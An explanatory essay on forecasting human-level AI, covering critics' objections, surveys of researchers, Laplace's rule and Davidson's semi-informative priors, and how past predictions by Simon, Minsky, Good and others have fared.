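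A newer argument is that a machine could think, but no one could train one to do so. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues imagine a learner that receives examples of situations and of what people do in them. In a feasible amount of time, it must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that a feasible method for this task would also give a fast randomised method for solving the hard problems in the class NP. Almost all computer scientists believe there is no fast method for those problems, so they conclude that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

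Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. It allows them to follow any pattern, including patterns built to defeat learning. Human behaviour follows one family of patterns, and a learning method's built-in tendencies may suit that family. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" exactly and show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. There is also a practical reason to doubt the theorem, since it sets a low bar and language models already predict what people write far better than chance.

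### What language models did to the objection

Allen and Greaves published in October 2011. A year later AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Cotra's data started from, won a major competition by a wide margin. Within a dozen years companies had systems that could hold a conversation, write programs and pass university exams, although nobody had first worked out the foundations of human cognition.

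Most of the ideas for a machine that converses in English already existed in 1999, though Aaronson says in the 2024 talk that people then would have laughed at anyone who claimed this. The ideas included neural networks and two standard techniques for adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors, backpropagation and gradient descent. He makes one exception for the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, but he thinks it probably only saved a few years of scaling. The other things needed were computing power, data and the willingness to pay for both.

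So the third step of Allen and Greaves's argument was wrong about a very wide range of intellectual work. Cannon (2011) had said so within days of their article, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model systems they do not understand. He expected scanning technology to make this possible, but the data that did so was text. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reports a different warning, that emulating networks of neurons and then vastly expanding the model would be a dead end costing many billions of dollars. Companies have since spent that much on a much cruder imitation of neurons. It has advanced a long way, but people still dispute whether it will stop short of human level.

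Experts in learning theory also failed to foresee recent progress in AI. Misha Belkin, who studies the mathematics of machine learning, wrote in a comment on Aaronson's 2023 post that researchers around 2010 thought they understood learning well, and that their theory suggested such progress should have been impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He thought they had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. An expert's feeling that something essential is missing is therefore weak evidence, at least when it comes from a theory that has not been tested at scale.

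Even so, human-level AI may need discoveries that no one has made yet. Allen and Greaves predicted no singularity by 2045, and they may still be right. A defender can also say that language models reproduced the easier part of intelligence and that the rest needs the science. This position is reasonable, but it is new, because in 2011 they expected the science to come before the advanced software.

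A better argument for the critics is that progress kept depending on new ideas. Aaronson noted in early 2024 that GPT-4 struggled with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and he had bet $100 that AI would win a gold medal there by 2026. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. They used reasoning models, and GPT-4 was not one. Aaronson got the date right, but someone who considered only larger versions of GPT-4 would not have foreseen how AI got there.

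Both sides can cite this case, and the arrival of reasoning models generally, as evidence. If researchers produce such ideas at a steady rate, a forecaster can extrapolate that rate like any other trend. But the record contains only a few large ideas over about fifteen years, and by the 1/√N rule, so few events are a poor basis for expecting the next one on schedule.

People also disagree about whether the industry would look for the next idea. Erik Larson, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Myth of AI* (2021) that "new ideas can’t be predicted", and that profit-seeking companies therefore neglect them in favour of narrow applications. A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten in 2026 argued more mildly that researchers will not fully commit to finding a new approach until the present one stops working. If so, a failure of present methods would weaken forecasts of early arrival the most, but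 it would also free an enormous number of well-funded people to search for whatever was missing.

### What critics now say is missing

The lists have changed since 2011. Critics today name particular abilities that people have and language models lack or have only weakly, and few still say that engineers must first explain the human brain. The most prominent are the AI researcher François Chollet, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Four abilities come up repeatedly.

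#### Learning during use

Unlike a new employee, who gets better at the job every week, a language model has internal numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Whatever it picks up in one conversation is gone in the next unless someone saves it as text for the model to reread. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued this point more forcefully than almost anyone.

The gap was still open in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes the start-up Noeri as saying that most AI "is trained once and then frozen". Noeri says its research shows that a model can keep learning after release and gain new abilities by doing so. Because Noeri is describing its own product, its claim is better evidence that people are working on the problem than that they have solved it.

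It is unclear whether continual learning requires a discovery. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspects that the obstacle is practicality and cost, in which case present methods would work with enough money. Another thinks that developers cannot add continual learning to a model that began by imitating text and would have to train for it from the start, which would mean that the largest training runs so far have gone in the wrong direction. Forecasters also have no trend to extend, because no widely accepted measure tracks continual learning from year to year the way task length tracks the ability to finish a job.

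#### Learning from few examples

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system that has practised a skill a billion times may perform it perfectly and still be unintelligent in this sense. By that standard, language models appear to learn very inefficiently. A child encounters about 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as much text.

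The comparison is partly unfair, because the model needs all that text only once. After training, it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Learning a task unlike anything in the training data is harder. *Hurtling through 2026* finds that agents learning a new game were still well below a top human player after 50 hours. But scores on the newest version of ARC-AGI, the puzzles Chollet designed to test the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, rose steeply in the same year. This ability is improving, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from faster learning and how much from more training data.

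#### Models of the physical world

LeCun's list centres on this one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed machines that learn how the world works largely by watching it, and then plan by predicting what their actions would do. He thinks text contains too little of this knowledge. In a podcast interview that January, he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this and that no language model, however large, would learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what would happen to the object.

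That was a bad example, but its failure does not refute LeCun's view, since a model can describe what happens to the object without being able to control a robot arm. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, return to his long interest in foundational methods. He left Meta in late 2025 to build systems of the kind he proposed. Such systems have had some success in predicting video and guiding robots, but none has yet matched language models at general intellectual work. His approach may still win, but so far the evidence that it is necessary consists mostly of his arguments.

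In 2025 Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous the way companies were training them, which was largely on video. Video does not record touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. He may well be right, but most forecasters define human-level AI in terms of intellectual work, which a system could do without manual dexterity. His objection applies in full only to definitions that include manual jobs.

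#### Reliability

Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail unpredictably, inventing facts or making errors no competent person would make, and that they should be combined with explicit reasoning over symbols to fix this. But the measured length of tasks that models complete with 80% success has grown about as fast as the length they complete with 50% success, which suggests that reliability is improving gradually, without the need for a new idea.

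If a more recent forecast is right, however, high reliability is falling behind on software tasks that are easy to check and need little invention. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will complete such tasks half the time even when they would take a person years to decades. At 90% success, it expects the length to be hours or days. Two working years is about 4,000 hours and a working week about 40, so the two lengths would differ by a factor of at least 100. The curve METR fitted to GPT-5 implies a factor of only about 16. Redwood Research warns that the figure for high reliability depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

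Unreliability should cause the most problems in work that combines many small decisions over weeks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continued difficulty running a business among its main pieces of evidence for the year.

#### Whether the four add up

Patel proposes judging the whole list by its effect on the economy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) he argues that it would be easier for companies to take on a truly human-level AI than a person. Hiring is risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, whereas a company could copy an AI it had already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so businesses should be willing to spend trillions on such a system. He estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable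 as the workers.

The conclusion was fair in 2025, although the gap was smaller than four orders of magnitude. Revenue that far below tens of trillions of dollars would be a few billion, and the leading companies were already earning more than that. 80,000 Hours lists the explosion of AI revenue first in its evidence for 2026. Anyone can also track whether a revenue gap is closing, which isn't possible with a missing insight.

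Patel also defends critics who keep changing their lists of what AI can't do. AI has overcome several obstacles that people once expected to be the last, including general language understanding and learning from a few examples in the instructions, yet it still can't do most jobs. He concludes that human-level work requires more than anyone realised. One could also conclude that critics are bad at picking obstacles that last. Both conclusions seem right, since AI has repeatedly overcome the obstacles on these lists without reaching human level.

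### Two surveys of researchers

Two surveys have asked people in the field something close to this question. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

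Given how the question was worded, this figure doesn't show that most experts think a discovery is missing, though newspapers often cite it as proof. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 through bigger models and the usual improvements in methods could also say that scaling up current approaches won't be enough by itself. The projections from training compute all assume algorithmic progress as well as scaling. The answer also depends on whether a respondent counted the training of reasoning models, then only months old, as a "current approach". The respondents were also self-selected and mostly from universities, while much of the work at the frontier happens in companies.

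The news site Cybernews asked a more direct question in a poll published in October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 54 (52.4%) said that a fundamental breakthrough is needed. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from the whole field, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 62% given the margin of error, so the poll cannot show that a majority holds this view. "Fundamental breakthrough" is also no better defined than "current approaches". Some researchers would count the transformer as one, while others, like Aaronson, would say it only saved a few years.

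The 76% and 52.4% figures come from surveys that asked different people different questions. A respondent could consistently have said in 2025 that scaling was unlikely to suffice and in 2026 that no fundamental breakthrough was needed. Some of the fall may still reflect people in the field changing their minds after eighteen months of rapid progress.

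## The view that no date can be given, and what probability is left

If human-level AI still needs a discovery, no one can schedule its arrival, but someone might make the discovery next year. A third position is therefore that we can't confidently project when human-level AI will arrive or confidently dismiss the possibility that it will arrive soon. Yudkowsky has argued for this position since at least 2008.

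In his comment under *The Singularity Is Far*, he accused Aaronson of mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He also wrote that fundamental breakthroughs are very hard to time and that Moore's law doesn't help. Physicists know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, he argued, so they can be fairly sure that no clever shortcut exists, but nobody understands intelligence that well. He expected AI to feel very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, whether the answer is five years away or a hundred.

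### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, added that no agreed warning sign will come before human-level AI. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected many signs that human-level AI was approaching, but thought people would dispute every one until the end.

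He gave several reasons why experts would not see it coming.

- To know that AGI is decades away, researchers would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find. They seldom learn that before the puzzle is complete.
- The date depends on what the best-informed people know, while almost everyone else judges from average knowledge.
- Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result has to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years.

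Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most of the AI experts agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident no one would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50% and 60% on these puzzles. The Winograd forecast held for the two years, but a system reached about 90% before the end of 2019. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that people can see only a year or two ahead.

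A reader's comment under the essay shows why there might be no warning. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need 20 rolls at the start, and still expects to need 20 just before the roll that succeeds. Human-level AI could arrive like this if it depends on one hidden discovery, but if it depends on many small improvements, people can measure them as they accumulate. The growth in task length since 2019 looks more like the second case, though it could still stall until someone makes a necessary discovery.

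Events since 2017 only partly support Yudkowsky's argument. People do still dispute every sign that AGI is near. But he thought AI researchers would accept that it was near only once AI seemed smart in conversation, which he treated as practically the same as having AGI. Chatbots now seem smart in conversation and still can't do much of the work people do. He also expected that people wouldn't feel free to say AGI might be ten years away until it was very close. Some heads of leading AI companies put it one to four years away, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Either AGI is close or he misjudged what people would be willing to say.

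### Flight and fission as evidence

Yudkowsky's historical examples are real, but they support him less well than they first appear to.

In 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Wilbur himself recounted the remark in a 1908 speech.

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Fermi ran the first one in December 1942. In the physicist Leo Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. That was a reasonable estimate, because nobody had yet measured whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases spare neutrons. Within months experiments showed that it does, and in August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about the bomb. The physicists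 closest to the work had more than three years' notice of the first chain reaction. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later put usable fission power fifty years off, but Yudkowsky has lost the source, so this claim deserves little weight.

In 1933, Ernest Rutherford called power from the atom "moonshine." He was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right that this would never be a practical source of power. His mistake was to overlook processes nobody had found yet, such as fission, which was discovered in 1938. That mistake is a better parallel to AI than the Fermi story.

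All three examples also concern technologies that arrived. Few people collect remarks by physicists of the 1950s who correctly thought fusion power was many decades away. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the wait was fifty years. He claims that experts say it about equally often whether a technology is near or decades away, so the remark is no evidence of how long the wait will be.

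To test whether expert pessimism is evidence that a technology is far off, we would need to know how often experts call a technology remote when it is near and how often they do so when it is far off. Suppose they do so 90% of the time when it is five years away and 95% of the time when it is fifty years away. Their pessimism would then barely change the odds that the technology is near. If the rates were 45% and 90%, it would halve those odds. Three examples show only that experts sometimes call a technology remote when it is near.

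### Laplace's rule

A forecaster who can't project a date can still give a probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same method works for a run of failures. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and count every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

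1 ÷ (n + 2)

To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Almost everything cancels:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

AI became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year counts as one trial, there were 70 trials without success by 2026, and 74 remain through the end of 2100. The chance of at least one success in those 74 years is 1 − 71/145, or about 51%. The same formula gives 5% by the end of 2030 and 25% by the end of 2050.

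The calculation uses no trend and no theory of intelligence, but it is too crude to trust. Before any trials, the rule gives the first one a 50% chance of success. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have put the chance of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten.

### Davidson's repair

Tom Davidson, whose later model added a feedback loop to Cotra's, tried to fix this. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. A second setting, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, is the number of "virtual successes", and it controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With that number set to 1 and a first-trial chance of f, the chance of success within the next m trials is

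m ÷ (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. The median wait, judged at the start, is 1/f − 1 trials, so choosing f = 1/300 amounts to expecting in 1956 that human-level AI would take about 300 years.

The table gives the chance of success by the end of 2100 for three starting dates and three values of f. The values are illustrations, not Davidson's own settings.

| Trials begin | f = 1/2 (Laplace) | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
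|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, with the rise of deep learning | 83% | 40% | 19% |
| 1956 | 51% | 30% | 17% |
| 10,000 years ago | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start of the trials from 1956 to 2012 raises the probability of success this century from 51% to 83%. With a more sensible first-trial probability, the choice between those two dates hardly matters. Starting at the dawn of civilisation, however, all but rules out success this century.

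That last row counts years, so it treats a year before computers existed as an equal chance to succeed as 2026. Davidson therefore also tried counting researcher-years and the computation available for AI. On those measures, most of the effort is recent or still to come, even if humanity has in some sense been trying for 10,000 years. Suppose all the work so far amounts to 70 units and people do another 630 by 2100. With f at 1/300 per unit, the chance of success by 2100 is 63%, compared with 17% when the trials are years. This assumes that each unit of effort is as productive as the last, which is doubtful if researchers find the easiest ideas first.

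Davidson set a demanding standard for AGI. Programs must be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He also considered versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements or is impossible. He estimated these probabilities in 2021.

| By | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer called the method "useless", objecting that a "first trial" at building AGI is not clear-cut, has no sensible probability, and has no bearing on whether later trials succeed. This is a good objection to any exact figure, since nothing that happened in 1956 settles what f should be. According to Sarma and colleagues, Davidson drew on the record of other attempts at transformative technology. That makes the choice of f less arbitrary, but someone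 still has to decide which attempts resemble AI. The method is most useful for showing how pessimistic a person would have had to be in 1956 to justify a given probability now.

These figures cover only human-level AI. To estimate the probability of the singularity, Nielsen proposed multiplying the probabilities of three steps, which are human-level AI, self-improvement and transformation. Using 0.51 from Laplace's rule for the first step and the midpoints of his moderate ranges for the other two gives 0.51 × 0.5 × 0.55, or about 14%. Starting from Davidson's 0.20 gives 5.5%. Nielsen wouldn't take seriously a figure of 1% or 99% for human-level AI within a century, because either would require an insight into how thought works that nobody has. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

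### What is wrong with each forecasting method

Forecasters who want more than a starting probability have to use evidence about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways to do this and found serious faults in all of them. Language models drafted most of their text and the human authors checked it, so the text is best read as a guide to the published debate. These are the main faults they list.

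- Expert surveys. Small changes of wording produce enormous changes in the answer. In one survey, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median for machines that outperform people at every task. Experts on AI also have no particular skill at forecasting, and people who are optimistic about AI may be likelier to enter the field.
- Forecasting platforms and prediction markets. A question has to have a checkable answer, so platforms ask about something narrower and easier than AGI, which probably makes the dates too early. Forecasters who do well on questions about next year may do badly on questions about 2050. Bettors must tie up their money for years, and with so few of them a rich participant could move the price.
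- Models based on computation. The estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and nobody has systematically replicated the influential models or tried to break them.
- Extrapolated trends. These can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and the link between a test score and general intelligence is unclear. Scores can also mislead. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on one popular test 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.
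- Investment. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI are betting that it will pay off. But the same companies make the boldest predictions, and some may spend mainly for fear of falling behind a rival.

No one can check any of these methods against the outcome, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues give specific predicted dates their lowest rating for robustness. They give their highest to growth in computing, growth in investment, and the movement of forecasts toward earlier dates. They treat that movement as a stronger signal because independent methods agree on it. This is too generous, because the methods may not be independent. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. Survey respondents, bettors and modellers have also watched the same products improve, so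 their dates may move together because they are reacting to the same evidence.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Many people feel that human-level AI this century is such a wild claim that it needs an exceptionally strong case. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, shared that reaction at first and tried to make it precise. People usually call a claim too wild when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the huge number of start-ups that never became that successful.

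Karnofsky then looked for a comparison that would make AI this century equally unlikely. He gave a probability of about two thirds to AI that can automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology by 2100. Davidson's method gives AGI a 20% probability by then. Moving from 20% to two thirds means raising the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, so the evidence about AI has to be eight times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. That is a substantial requirement, but ordinary evidence can meet it. Karnofsky's figure for 2036 was a little over 10%, and moving to that from Davidson's 8% takes hardly any evidence.

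The larger claim, that AI will make this the most important century in history, needs much stronger evidence. Karnofsky thought a fair starting probability for any century might be about 1 in 1,000, and he put the chance for this one at 15–30%. To reach even 15%, the evidence has to raise the odds by a factor of nearly 200.

Economic growth gave him another reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and he thought AI of this kind could raise that to 100% or more. There was no sign of such a change in the growth figures of 2021, which made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. Growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, and one extrapolation of that pattern puts an explosion in growth between 2043 and 2065, though he didn't rest his forecast on it. But this objection concerns AI's effect on the economy, and a system could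 match people's abilities for some time before that effect appeared in growth statistics.

Showing that a forecast is unreliable leaves the event as likely as it was before the forecast, though critics sometimes conclude that the event won't happen. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster predicts rain whenever a coin lands heads. After hearing the forecast, you should still think the chance of rain is 30%. A prediction of rain would be evidence against rain only if the forecaster were wrong more often than chance. In the same way, someone who rejects every projection of human-level AI has to fall back on a starting probability that is above zero.

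Putting the probability of human-level AI by 2100 close to zero requires a strong opinion. With yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success, the probability falls below 5% only if f is below about 1 in 1,300, which means expecting in 1956 a wait of more than 1,300 years. Aaronson's old guess of centuries or millennia was a strong opinion of this kind, and it needed a reason beyond the fact that nobody knew how to build the machine. Someone who is unsure has to spread probability widely, with some of it on the next few years and some beyond 2100. Such a spread doesn't support confidence in 2030, but it leaves a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive within a lifetime.

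## How past forecasts of human-level AI have fared

Both sides of the dispute cite earlier forecasts as evidence. Critics point to the founders of AI, who expected machines to match people within a generation. People who expect human-level AI soon point to the past two years, when AI improved faster than most forecasters had predicted.

### The founders' forecasts

Critics most often quote a forecast by Herbert Simon, an economist who co-wrote some of the first AI programs. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (RealClearBooks, 2020) dates the sentence to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces it to 1960. So the deadline was 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either year.

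The usual reading of Simon's forecast seems fair, although Muehlhauser, who looked up many of the early forecasts in their original context, thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, but his reason was economic. He still thought machines would be technically able to do those jobs. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

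Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, probably never made the forecast he is most famous for. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation made up. The reporter mistakenly called Alan Turing "Ronald", and another researcher he interviewed also complained of imaginary quotations. But Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI.

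Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was one of several he made. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted the intelligence explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

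*When Is the Singularity?* (Markoff, 2016) reports that John McCarthy told his Pentagon funders in the early 1960s that a machine with human-level intelligence would take a decade. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more doubtful, and wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Pierce, who died in 2002 without seeing human-level AI, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

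AI's founders had not measured how far they had to go. In 1961, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. The founders also expected to write most of the rules of intelligence by hand, whereas current projections concern networks that learn from data. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against methods that did not exist then.

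One of their mistakes could recur with any method, though. Many of them believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. In 1982 a writer for *Fortune* called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy," in which people see a simple program work and conclude that a truly intelligent one will follow. Anyone who thinks a high benchmark score means we are most of the way to human-level AI is making the same assumption.

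### A poll from 1972

The views in the earliest known poll of AI researchers differed from those in the famous quotations. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In the version Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

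AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that almost all participants in the poll expected to wait more than twenty years. That overstates their caution, since only about three quarters did on Muehlhauser's figures. Still, Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of almost every survey since. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year forecasts expired in 2022, so that share is now about 42%.

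The poll was crude. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. But 63 people answered this question, and the main database of AI predictions holds only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Those are mostly public statements, which tend to be more optimistic. Most early AI papers include no estimate of how long human-level AI would take.

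Forecasts remained rare over the next two decades. Muehlhauser reports only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated from trends in computer power. The commercial boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. By 1977 McCarthy had replaced his ten-year estimate with a range of five to 500 years, which was unlikely to be wrong but too wide to plan around.

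### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They used a database of 257 published AI predictions, 95 of which included a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if the only date given was for partial or superhuman AI, he used it unchanged.

Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. Experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise adds nothing to a forecast of this kind. This didn't surprise them, because experts develop good judgment where they quickly learn whether they were right, and human-level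 AI doesn't exist yet to give forecasters that feedback.

The experts' dates cluster only moderately, since about two thirds of them fell outside the popular range. The groups are so small that the five-point difference between experts and non-experts has a margin of error of about twenty points, so a considerable difference could have gone undetected. AI Impacts also published an article on an error in the study, and Muehlhauser (2016) lists that article as a source in a separate review of AI timelines.

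The predictors were also unrepresentative of the field. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of the same collection to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The database appears to count Michie's whole poll as one prediction.

The 15 failures are also what we would expect to see whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred. Until it arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed.

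Forecasts are more suspect if the predicted wait never gets shorter. Muehlhauser estimated by eye, from a chart of past forecasts, that the median date had moved about one year later with each calendar year. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter wait seems unreasonable without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident. If forecasters were still doing this, their dates would keep getting later. Cotra's median instead moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022, cutting the expected wait from 30 years to 18. She was not just repeating the same number of years, though her 2040 estimate could still be wrong.

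Muehlhauser's 2016 forecast has held up. He confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and he gave a 70% chance that it would arrive in about 10 to 120 years. He defined human-level AI as a machine that could match the typical worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training.

### Dates within the forecaster's own lifetime

Some critics suspect that people predict human-level AI within their lifetime because they hope it will save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Rodney Brooks recalled that each predicted date fell around the predictor's seventieth birthday. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, used anecdotal evidence to generalise this pattern into the "Maes–Garreau law", named after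 Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date within the predictor's lifetime.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, expressed a broader version of the suspicion in "In the Year 9595," a 2012 article in *Scientific American*. He distrusts anyone who "writes himself and his generation into the forecast" of the biggest event in human history, and wishes a futurist would, for once, predict it for 2525 or 7510. People have hoped for eternal life throughout history, he argues, and we should assume our own time is not special.

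His suspicion is a reason to check the forecaster's argument, but rejecting every forecast that flatters the forecaster's generation would mean rejecting the true ones too. Shermer himself thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, because neuroscientists understood so little about the nervous system of a roundworm, let alone a person's. Like Allen and Greaves, he assumed that engineers must understand the brain first.

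Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that death, about 17% would fall in this ten-year window. The pattern Maes noticed among her colleagues is therefore barely visible in the larger sample.

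The test covers only a strict version of the law, in which people predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. They might still prefer dates well within their lifetimes, and the count of 12 out of 55 can't show whether they do. This would be hard to test, because a 30-year-old who honestly expects AI in twenty years will also expect to live to see it. Maes's list also concerned copying minds, which would offer a much more direct escape from death than human-level AI.

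### Vinge's range and Kurzweil's bet

Vinge's well-known forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is still open.

Markoff's *New York Times* article called it a misconception that computers will outstrip human capabilities within many of our lifetimes. He argued that Moore's law seemed about to stall, and took this as further evidence against a quick path to thinking machines. Transistors did become harder to shrink, but developers kept getting more computation from other chip designs and much larger budgets. His conclusion may still prove right, but this reason for it did not hold up.

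Kurzweil has bet money on his date. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity rather than to the winner. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*).

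The test is much harder than fooling someone in a short chat. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, quotes the rules. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each, for 24 hours in all. Only a test that the foundation arranges will count.

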